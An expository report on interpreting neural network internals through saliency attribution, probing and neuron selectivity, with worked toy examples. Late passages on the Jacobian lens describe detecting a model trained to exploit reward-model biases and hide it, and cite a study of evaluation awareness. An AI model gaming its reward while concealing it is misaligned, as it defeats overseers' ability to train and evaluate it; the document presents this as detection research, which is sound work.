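# Saliency attribution and probing as ways to interpret neural network internals

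## What it means to say a network component represents something

Saliency attribution and probing are two families of methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. A saliency method scores how strongly the network's output depends on a piece of its input or on one of its internal parts. Probing examines what the internal parts contain. Researchers train a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a lion, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers use both methods to support statements such as "this neuron represents lions". That statement can mean at least three different things, and a result that supports one of them may not support the others.

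### Activations, directions and gradients

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs one score per class. The network computes its output through layers of units, or neurons. A typical unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum z, often max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. The weights are then fixed, and each input produces its own pattern of numbers in every layer.

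A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The activations of a layer with 500 units form a vector, a point in 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of units, such as 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40. A single unit is the special case where that unit has all the weight. Directions matter because networks often spread a concept over many units, and one unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. In this report, "component" means any internal part under study, whether a unit, a direction, a whole layer, or an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another).

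The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when that unit's activation increases slightly and the other activations in its layer stay fixed. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the weights during training, can also compute them for activations and input pixels. In an intervention, the researcher sets an activation to a chosen value while the network runs and observes the output. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component, most simply by setting its activation to zero.

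The oldest of these measurements, selectivity, comes from neuroscience. Physiologists recorded which stimuli made a nerve cell fire and called the cell selective for them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace the practice back through Barlow (1972) and Hubel and Wiesel (1959) to Adrian and Sherrington in the early twentieth century, and apply its vocabulary to artificial neurons. Saliency maps for deep image classifiers go back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that where the gradient is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot, and that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. Linear probes date from *Understanding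 intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations without changing the network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

### Encoded, extractable, used

A layer in a simple chain computes its activations only from the layer before it, so it cannot hold more information about the input than that layer does. This is known as the data processing inequality. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes performed better on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six successive measuring points of equal width. (The probes were given averages over the image, so the inequality does not strictly apply to those figures, but the pattern recurred in other networks.) Deeper layers hold the information in a form that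 is easier for a probe to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger only from the photograph.

Saying that a component represents a property can mean any of three things. The property is *encoded* in the component if the activations carry information about it, whether or not a simple probe could recover it. It is *extractable* if a stated family of probes, such as linear classifiers, can predict it from the activations. The network *uses* the property if changing the information the component carries about it changes the network's output.

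Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give short proofs that these notions are distinct. To show that a property can be encoded without being extractable, they take a random number M from a bell curve centered on zero and a representation that keeps only M². M² reveals the size of M but not its sign. Under squared error, no function of M² predicts M better than always guessing zero, so M is encoded but no reader can recover it. The result depends on exactly which property is named, since the size of M, unlike M itself, is perfectly extractable. More often, extraction fails because the reader's means are limited. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, mention the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need a great deal of further processing to read, and the encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone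 with the key.

Being able to extract information from a network component also doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses the word. Baker and colleagues stress that linear decoding from a brain area or a network layer has the same limit. It can show that information is available in a convenient format, but not that anything downstream uses it. Neuroscientists hold that the brain area MT represents the direction of motion partly because intervening on it changed monkeys' judgements of which way a field of dots was moving.

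A network can also use information that is hard to extract, because the rest of the network may process it in far more complicated ways than any linear probe does. Physiologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain drives its strike at prey, but they still debate exactly what the activity there represents and in what format.

Under Su and Zhang's formal definition, a classifier uses a property M if setting M itself to a different value changes the prediction. This definition applies to the classifier as a whole. Changing M in the input may change the output even if the component under study does not contribute, because M can affect the output by another route. A claim about one component therefore has to be tested by changing that component directly.

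Philosophers often ask for a further condition. On Harding's (2023) account, which Millière and Buckner follow, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can also misrepresent the feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition as a criterion and objects to tying representation to a particular task. Researchers can ask whether a property is encoded, extractable or used without settling this dispute, and these are the questions that probes and gradients help answer.

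### A network with two units

A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two internal units that simply copy them:

h1 = x1, h2 = x2

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2·h1)

If h1 is 0, the output is 1 − 1 = 0, and if h1 is 1, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. The output therefore always equals x1, and the formula does not include h2.

A probe can predict x2 from h2 without error using only the rule "answer 1 if h2 exceeds one half", but this is not evidence that the network uses x2. As h1 rises from 0, y increases with a slope of 2 until h1 reaches one half, then stays constant. The gradient of y with respect to h1 is therefore 0 at h1 = 1, but h1 still matters there because setting it to 0 changes y from 1 to 0.

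| Measurement | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for the input that the unit copies | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient of y when x1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of y when x1 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on y of changing the unit from 1 to 0 | y falls from 1 to 0 | none |

A probe can therefore suggest that the network uses a unit when it does not, and a gradient can miss a unit that the network does use. Combining the two methods does not distinguish the units here. For an input with x1 = 1, both units get a perfect probe score and a zero gradient, and only the intervention shows that one determines the output and the other has no effect on it.

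The gradient correctly implies that lowering h1 from 1 to 0.9 leaves y unchanged, but it can mislead when read as the effect of a large change. It can also overestimate that effect: at h1 = 0, the slope of 2 suggests that raising h1 to 1 would raise y by 2, but y rises by only 1. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that gradient explanations of internal neurons hold only as far as the local straight-line approximation does. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a reference value, gives the correct total of 1 in this case.

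The same network also shows the difference between encoded and extractable information. The values of h1 and h2 together determine whether x1 and x2 differ, but no linear classifier on the two units can get more than three of the four possible inputs right. A slightly more expressive classifier gets all four.

### What it takes to certify a claim

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets a demanding standard for good evidence. In her 1996 wording, quoted in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, a hypothesis passes a severe test to the extent that the passing result would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) extends this to evidence in general, so that data support a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by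 Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks by having researchers ask how likely their method is to reveal that the mechanism they have in mind is absent, if it is.

The probe's accuracy on h2 meets this standard as evidence for one claim but not for another. It is good evidence that a linear classifier can extract x2 from h2, because perfect accuracy on plenty of fresh examples would be very unlikely otherwise. But the toy network doesn't use x2, and the probe scores 100% anyway, so the accuracy is no evidence that the network uses x2. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), one of the field's standard failures is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about, as when researchers report linear decodability of a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

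Negative results need the same scrutiny. A probe may fail because the property is missing, because the probe is too simple, or because there is too little data. Su and Zhang had too little data in a benchmark on drone videos. Their probe's predictions correlated with the drone's radial velocity at only 0.08, but with their sample the test could not reliably detect any correlation below about 0.6, so the null result is almost no evidence about what the network encodes.

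Even when an interpretation passes a test it could have failed, another explanation may fit the result equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a finding about gender is consistent with the system using gender directly or using profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations are reproducible, and their predictions differ only on unfamiliar inputs, so telling them apart requires testing on such inputs.

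### The case for falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos, then both at Facebook AI Research, examined saliency and single-neuron selectivity together because they saw the same problem in both. Researchers had relied on intuition without checking it, which in some cases led to illusory progress. In particular, they had not verified that a method reflects meaningful properties of the network under study, or that the examples shown are typical. Unchecked intuition can mislead in high-dimensional systems. For example, a bell curve in one dimension has most of its mass near the centre, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell some distance from the centre.

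Many saliency methods fail the requirements proposed for them. If two inputs differ in a single feature and the network's predictions differ, that feature should get a nonzero score. A feature the network does not depend on should score zero, and two networks with identical behaviour should get identical maps. The gradient fails the first requirement at h1 = 1, where the slope is flat. Leavitt and Morcos argue that such faults can go unnoticed because gradients emphasise edges and human eyes are drawn to edges, so a map will tend to look sensible whether or not it reflects the model. Looking sensible is therefore a weak test in Mayo's terms, since almost any map would pass it.

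A neuron with a recognisable preference may not have a single, well-defined job, and its behaviour may not be representative of the whole network's. Even the preference can be misidentified. In an example from Huszár, a neuron responds to random noise, but a search for its "optimal" input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that excites it. Ablation results also raise doubts about whether the most selective neurons matter most, and suggest that class selectivity may be a poor guide to how a network functions. One proposed alternative is to study patterns across many neurons, for example with linear probes. A probe on a whole layer doesn't depend on any one neuron having a well-defined role, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

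Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They illustrate this by strengthening one hypothesis in stages. The very weak version holds that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of network function, which no observation could contradict because "the foundation" is undefined. The weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding such neurons would prove little, because some will appear by chance and others may exist without mattering, as h2 does in the toy network.

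The average version is a causal claim that ablation can test. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This test is still fairly easy to pass, because damage to a network may lower its accuracy whatever the damaged neurons respond to. The strong version specifies where the damage should appear and how large it should be. Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on patterns across neurons. If so, removing a curve direction that mixes several units should lower accuracy more than removing single units does.

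The strong version is a more severe test, since general damage would be unlikely to produce a loss that is confined to round objects and graded by selectivity. But Leavitt and Morcos somewhat overstate what it can show. They say it separates necessity from sufficiency, although both of its experiments are ablations, and earlier in the same paper they argue that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient or whether a network had to learn it. The comparison between directions and single units also lacks a control. Removing a direction along which activations vary widely is likely to do more harm than removing one along which they barely vary, whatever either encodes, so a fair test would include random directions with the same spread.

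## How gradient saliency is computed, from inputs to internal units

One forward pass and one backward pass through a network give the gradient of an output with respect to every input pixel and every internal activation. Ablation requires a separate forward pass for each component tested. Large networks have millions of activations per input, so researchers often use gradients to estimate effects that would take too long to measure by intervening on each activation. Gradient methods differ in how they turn gradients into estimates.

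### The gradient and gradient × input

Simonyan and colleagues start from a model in which the importance of each pixel is obvious. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score S is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

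This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and w is the gradient. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry of w, which discards whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. For a colour image, they keep the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

They processed the maps and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained without labels for object position. However, entries are scored on where the object is, and a network may also rely on the object's surroundings.

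Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for each input by that input's value, giving xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ for an output F. This estimates how much each input adds to the output, whereas the gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to that input. For F = 3·x1 − 2·x2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 4, the gradients are 3 and −2, and the products are 3 and −8. Here the products add up to F, which is −5, but they generally do not for a nonlinear function.

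### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both scores fail where the output has levelled off. Consider the function

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and x is the only possible cause. The slope is 5·e^(−5x), which falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1. The gradient is therefore 0.034, and so is gradient × input. Both suggest that x hardly matters. This problem is known as saturation.

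Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address it by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of whatever the input contains. The integrated gradient for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and multiplying it by the change in xᵢ gives a change in output. For the saturating function with baseline 0, the average slope is 0.993 and xᵢ changes by 1, so the score is 0.993.

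Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points, and a gap between the computed total and F(x) − F(x′) shows that it needs more steps. For the saturating function, the total should be 0.993. Using the far end of each of ten equal steps gives only 0.766, because those points miss the steep start, while a hundred steps give 0.969. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

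In the toy network, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2·h1). Between h1 = 0 and h1 = 1, the slope is 2 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so the integrated gradient from baseline 0 is

(1 − 0) · (½·2 + ½·0) = 1

The slope with respect to h2 is 0 everywhere, so h2 gets a score of 0. The scores add up to 1, the total change in y.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x1, x2), when x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and both baselines are 0. x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, so it gets the full score of 1 and x2 gets 0. The Shapley–Shubik method instead switches the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value and averages over both orders, which gives each input ½. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring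 one seems somewhat subjective. They favor the straight line because it is simple and gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values.

Integrated gradients can be seen as gradient × input with a correction for curvature. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider any attribution method that is complete, gives zero to inputs the function ignores, and gives a sum of functions the sum of their attributions. They prove that for smooth functions, the attribution equals gradient × (input − baseline) plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the function is linear, but in the saturating example it makes up 0.960 of the total attribution of 0.993. Their upper bound on the remainder grows with both the curvature and the number of inputs, so it guarantees little for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values.

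### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. The purpose is to remove the speckle in saliency maps that arises because gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical images. If the noise is large enough, the average also includes gradients from outside a flat region, where the gradient is zero. At h1 = 1 in the toy network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes h1 below 0.5 in about 16% of draws, which raises the average gradient from 0 to 0.32. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average stays almost exactly 0.

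Guided backpropagation changes how the signal passes back through max(0, z) units. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through only if the unit was active on the forward run, and guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive. The maps look sharper, but they no longer show the network's gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the method still gives zero to an input whose effect has saturated.

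Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer, in which each channel forms a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the image. It weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in that channel, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values in the sum to zero. The result is a coarse heat map for one class, built from internal activations rather than pixels.

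### Treating a layer as the input

The same formulas work inside a network. The layers after any chosen layer form a function of that layer's activations, so each activation has a gradient. For a unit with activation h, gradient × activation is h · ∂F/∂h.

The difficulties carry over as well. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, note that the activation of a max(0, z) unit is never negative, so the activation alone cannot show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. Gradient × activation can also overshoot. If a unit feeds into max(0, h − 1) and h is 1.1, the output is 0.1 but gradient × activation is 1.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues place their version of this example just below h = 1, where the slope is actually 0. The overshoot appears just above it.)

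They propose a score called conductance, which measures how much of the integrated-gradients attribution passes through a hidden unit:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The product inside the integral is the effect of input i on the output through h. The individual terms show which inputs act through the unit, and their sum gives the unit's total importance. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

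This version was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it with the chain rule. Added over all the inputs, the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂h/∂xᵢ are just the rate at which h changes as α increases, so

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h · dh/dα) dα

To compute this, a program runs the network at a series of points between the baseline and the input. It multiplies the slope at each point by the change in h since the previous point and adds up the products. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this form to find important neurons in a model that scores how well documents match a search query.

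Conductance is therefore integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, along the path the activations follow when the input moves in a straight line. That path is often curved, and a different path can give different scores. Suppose a layer has two units, a = x and b = x², and the output is a·b. As the input x goes from 0 to 1, the output does too.

| How the activations move from zero | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
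|---|---|---|---|
| As they do when x rises steadily (conductance) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both in a straight line (integrated gradients on the layer) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One rises while the other stays at its actual value | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Dai and colleagues used the method in the last row to look for "knowledge neurons" in the language model BERT. They gave BERT factual sentences with a word missing, such as the name of a country's capital. They define a neuron's score as the integral of the slope of the correct word's probability as that neuron goes from zero to its actual activation and the others stay fixed. Because only one neuron changes, the score equals, apart from numerical error, the probability at its actual activation minus the probability with it set to zero, which is the effect of ablating that neuron alone. In the example, setting either unit to zero makes the product zero, so each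 unit gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, each a group of units that detect the same pattern at different positions. Over 100 images, they had to remove an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the predicted class. They compared conductance with internal influence, which averages the slopes without multiplying by the change in activation. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images.

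Conductance did less well in a second test, in which Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time. The drop in the class score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and at 0.92 with gradient × activation. They discount the higher figure because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step. But in this test, gradient × activation was still the better score for a researcher who wants to predict the effect of single ablations. Completeness does not help with this, since it guarantees only that the conductance scores add up to the change in output when the whole layer returns to its baseline.

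### Estimating a swap with attribution patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the other run into the current run, and records how much the output changes. Each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the result for every component from one gradient:

estimated change in output = (other activation − current activation) · ∂F/∂h

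The gradient comes from the current run. For a component with many activations, the dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and summing the products. With the sign reversed, Shrikumar and colleagues tested this formula on a digit classifier as "gradient × difference-from-reference". It took 14 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance, but they advise against it in most cases because of saturation.

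Suppose a unit h affects the output through the function 1 − e^(−5h), with h = 0.2 in the current run and h = 0.3 in the other run. The slope at 0.2 is 1.84, so the estimated effect of swapping in the other run's activation is 0.1 · 1.84 = 0.184. Actually swapping it raises the output from 0.632 to 0.777, a change of 0.145, so the estimate is about a quarter too high.

The estimate gets much worse when the two activations are further apart. If h is 1 in the other run, the estimate is 0.8 · 1.84 = 1.47, about four times the true change of 0.361. In the opposite direction, from 1 to 0.2, the slope is only 0.034, so the estimate is −0.027, about a thirteenth of the true change of −0.361. Averaging the slope over several points between the two activations corrects both estimates but requires more runs.

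### The choice of output and baseline

All these scores depend on which output the researcher picks. Suppose a component adds 1 to the raw score of every class. Its contribution to any one class's raw score is 1, but it has no effect on the probabilities, because the softmax function that converts raw scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between them. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average contribution across all classes from each class's contribution.

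Gradients can also saturate when they are taken from a class's probability. The slope of the probability p with respect to the class's raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a component can seem unimportant because the network is already confident. The result also depends on which score a researcher measures. In a language model, a component that promotes the names of capitals in general could have a large effect on the score for "Paris" but almost none on the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

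The baseline matters just as much. In the toy network, the integrated gradient at h1 = 1 is 1 from a baseline of 0, but 0 from a baseline of 0.5, because y has already reached 1 there. Researchers often use averages as baselines, and 0.5 is the average of h1 over the four possible inputs. With this baseline, h1 gets a score of 0 when it is on and −1 when it is off, even though it alone determines the output.

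Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, and suggest a black image for object recognition. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel always scores 0 against a black baseline, even if the network relies on its being black. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including random training examples and blurred images. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

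Even with a sensible output and baseline, a score measures the size of a component's effect, not the property the component represents. The score for h1 would be 1 whether x1 recorded a lion or a watermark in the photograph. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter with high conductance for several images from different classes, highlighted the pixels that acted through it, and concluded that it responds to glare. Another filter seemed to respond to red regions. They used conductance to find the filters and pixels, but people chose the labels by looking at examples, and any other property those regions shared would also fit.

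### Reading words from averaged gradients

Gradients can supply labels for internal activations if the model's outputs already have names. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words that an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

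A language model holds a vector of activations for each position in the text, and every layer updates it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, W, that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. (A token is a word or part of a word.) This gives each token a score for coming next. The Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how each number in the final vector changes with each number in an earlier layer's vector. Gurnee and colleagues compute it in three steps:

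1. They take the gradients of the final-layer vectors at the current position and all later ones with respect to the vector h at an earlier layer.
2. They average these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer.
3. They multiply h by J, apply the model's usual rescaling, and multiply by W to get a score for every token.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) rewrites the ranking in a form that shows its link to saliency. Each token w has a direction d(w) in the layer's activation space, and its rank depends on the dot product of d(w) with the activation h. This is gradient × activation, except that d(w) is a gradient averaged over many contexts instead of one taken from the current context, and the researcher scores every token instead of choosing one output.

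The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from how the model uses it in one context. It can also avoid saturation. In the toy network, the slope for h1 averages 1 over the four inputs, so the averaged gradient times the activation is 1 at h1 = 1, where the local slope is 0. But positive and negative slopes can cancel in the average. If a component raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average slope is zero, so the lens would miss it even though the model uses it in every context.

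Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that such a readout might only reflect a computation happening elsewhere. To test this, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

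In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the direction for a different item brought that item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then built concept vectors without the lens, using the model's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about lightning". They split each vector into a part that 16 lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size, swaps worked in 59% of trials with the first part and 5% with the remainder.

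Some of this success is expected, because the lens directions are defined as those that make a word more likely, and the test checks whether the model says that word. The spider example is better evidence that the model uses the content in its reasoning, because swapping in "ant" makes the model output "6" rather than "ant". In a similar test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

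The model also uses information that these swaps do not change. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using it.

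The lens also detected a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. They had taught it to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated prompts such as an arithmetic question. Neither word appeared for a model without that training. This is good evidence that the training left a detectable trace, though the researchers knew which words to look for.

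The Jacobian lens improves on an older method, the logit lens, which applies W directly to earlier activations as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. On the model with the hidden goal, the logit lens found neither word. The advantage was smaller when *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on another language model, Minerva-7B, looking for prompts on which the model appears to suppress a word. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens detected 25 such prompts and the logit lens 21. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, somewhat less reliably. A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to match the model's final output, and they found that it tends to skip to the answer instead of showing the steps before it.

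Unlike a linear probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, but its labels can only be single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection" therefore appears as two separate entries, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readouts from later layers.

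Detecting a broader property requires choosing which words count as signs of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies whether a model recognises that it is being tested, adds up the probabilities that the lens assigns to lists of related words. The result depends on the chosen words as well as on the model, much as an ordinary saliency score depends on the chosen output.

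## How probes and neuron selectivity are measured

Unlike the Jacobian lens, a probe can test for any property for which the researcher has labelled examples, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a sentence. Most measures of single neurons also need labelled examples, but they compare the neuron's responses without training anything.

### Training a probe

A typical experiment appears in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026). Each prompt is a list of 20 statements, and each statement names an object and the lettered box that holds it. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model's activations contain each item's place in the list. They proceeded as follows:

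1. They labelled every item with its place, from 1 to 20.
2. They ran the model with its weights frozen and recorded the activations at the box's letter in layer 15, halfway through the network. This gave 1,280 numbers per item.
3. They trained a probe to predict the place from those numbers, using 20,000 items from 1,000 prompts.
4. They measured the probe's accuracy on 1,000 new prompts. Random guessing would score 5%.
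5. They did this eight times, with fresh prompts and a new probe each time, and reported the average accuracy and its spread.

The probe is a single formula:

p(y | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations and y is the label. W has one row of weights for each label, and b has one constant for each label. Multiplying h by a label's row and adding its constant gives that label's score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. With three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable by lowering the average of −log p(correct label).

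With 20 labels and 1,280 activations, this probe has 25,620 parameters, more than the 20,000 examples it learns from. It could memorise many of those examples, so only its accuracy on new prompts matters. To discourage memorising, the researchers penalised large weights. They also rescaled every activation to the same spread.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property. If the key always came first in the list, a probe could find the first item by detecting the key. The researchers therefore shuffled the objects between prompts. Such correlations are harder to remove from ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may be detecting the other.

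### Linear and nonlinear probes

The softmax probe is linear. For a yes-or-no property, it compares one weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it can succeed only if a flat boundary separates most of the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. Researchers often prefer linear probes because the network's own units also compute weighted sums, so a single unit could in principle detect any property that a linear probe can. Researchers who use only linear probes are assuming that linear encoding is the format that matters.

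A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer between the activations and the answer. The usual choice is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of ordinary units. In the toy network, no linear probe on h1 and h2 can always tell whether the inputs differ, but an MLP with two hidden units can, by computing

max(0, h1 − h2) + max(0, h2 − h1)

which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.

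But the toy network never compares its inputs; the probe does, using two copied values. Barez and colleagues warn that a complex probe may show only that the property can be computed from the activations. They recommend using simple probes where possible and being cautious when an MLP succeeds but a linear probe fails. Linear probes have a milder form of the same problem, since they can add up weak clues from hundreds of units that the network itself never combines. Researchers try to measure how much the probe itself contributes to the result using control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, and scores that count the bits needed to describe the labels.

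### The class selectivity index

A probe combines many units, so its accuracy doesn't reveal what any one of them responds to. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience for this purpose. They averaged a neuron's activation over all the test images in each class, took the class with the highest average, and compared it with the average across the other classes:

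class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If a neuron averages 0.9 for lions and 0.1 for the other classes, its index is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. A neuron with the same average for every class scores 0, and a neuron that is active for only one class scores 1.

This range holds only if activations are never negative, as with max(0, z) units. Averages of 0.1 and −0.05 would give an index of 3. *Feature contamination* (2024) accounts for units that can go negative by using absolute values in the denominator. It also replaces μ_rest with the average over all classes, including the top one, so a neuron that averages 0.9 for one of ten classes and 0.1 for the other nine scores 0.67 instead of 0.8. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

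A neuron with a low selectivity index can still carry a lot of information about class. Suppose a neuron always outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five. Its output always identifies which group of five an image's class belongs to, but its index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss neurons with information about many classes. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does capture this information, and got similar results. Those analyses included ablations to test whether selective neurons matter to the network, which the index alone cannot show.

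### How a neuron with a high index can be a poor detector

The index compares averages, which can hide many exceptions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 100 images each, and a neuron outputs 0.9 for every lion. For each of the other classes, it outputs 1 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.1. Its index is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, a lion detector based on this neuron would pick out all 100 lions and 9,990 other images, so 99% of its detections would be wrong. A threshold between 0.9 and 1 would exclude every lion and keep all 9,990 other images.

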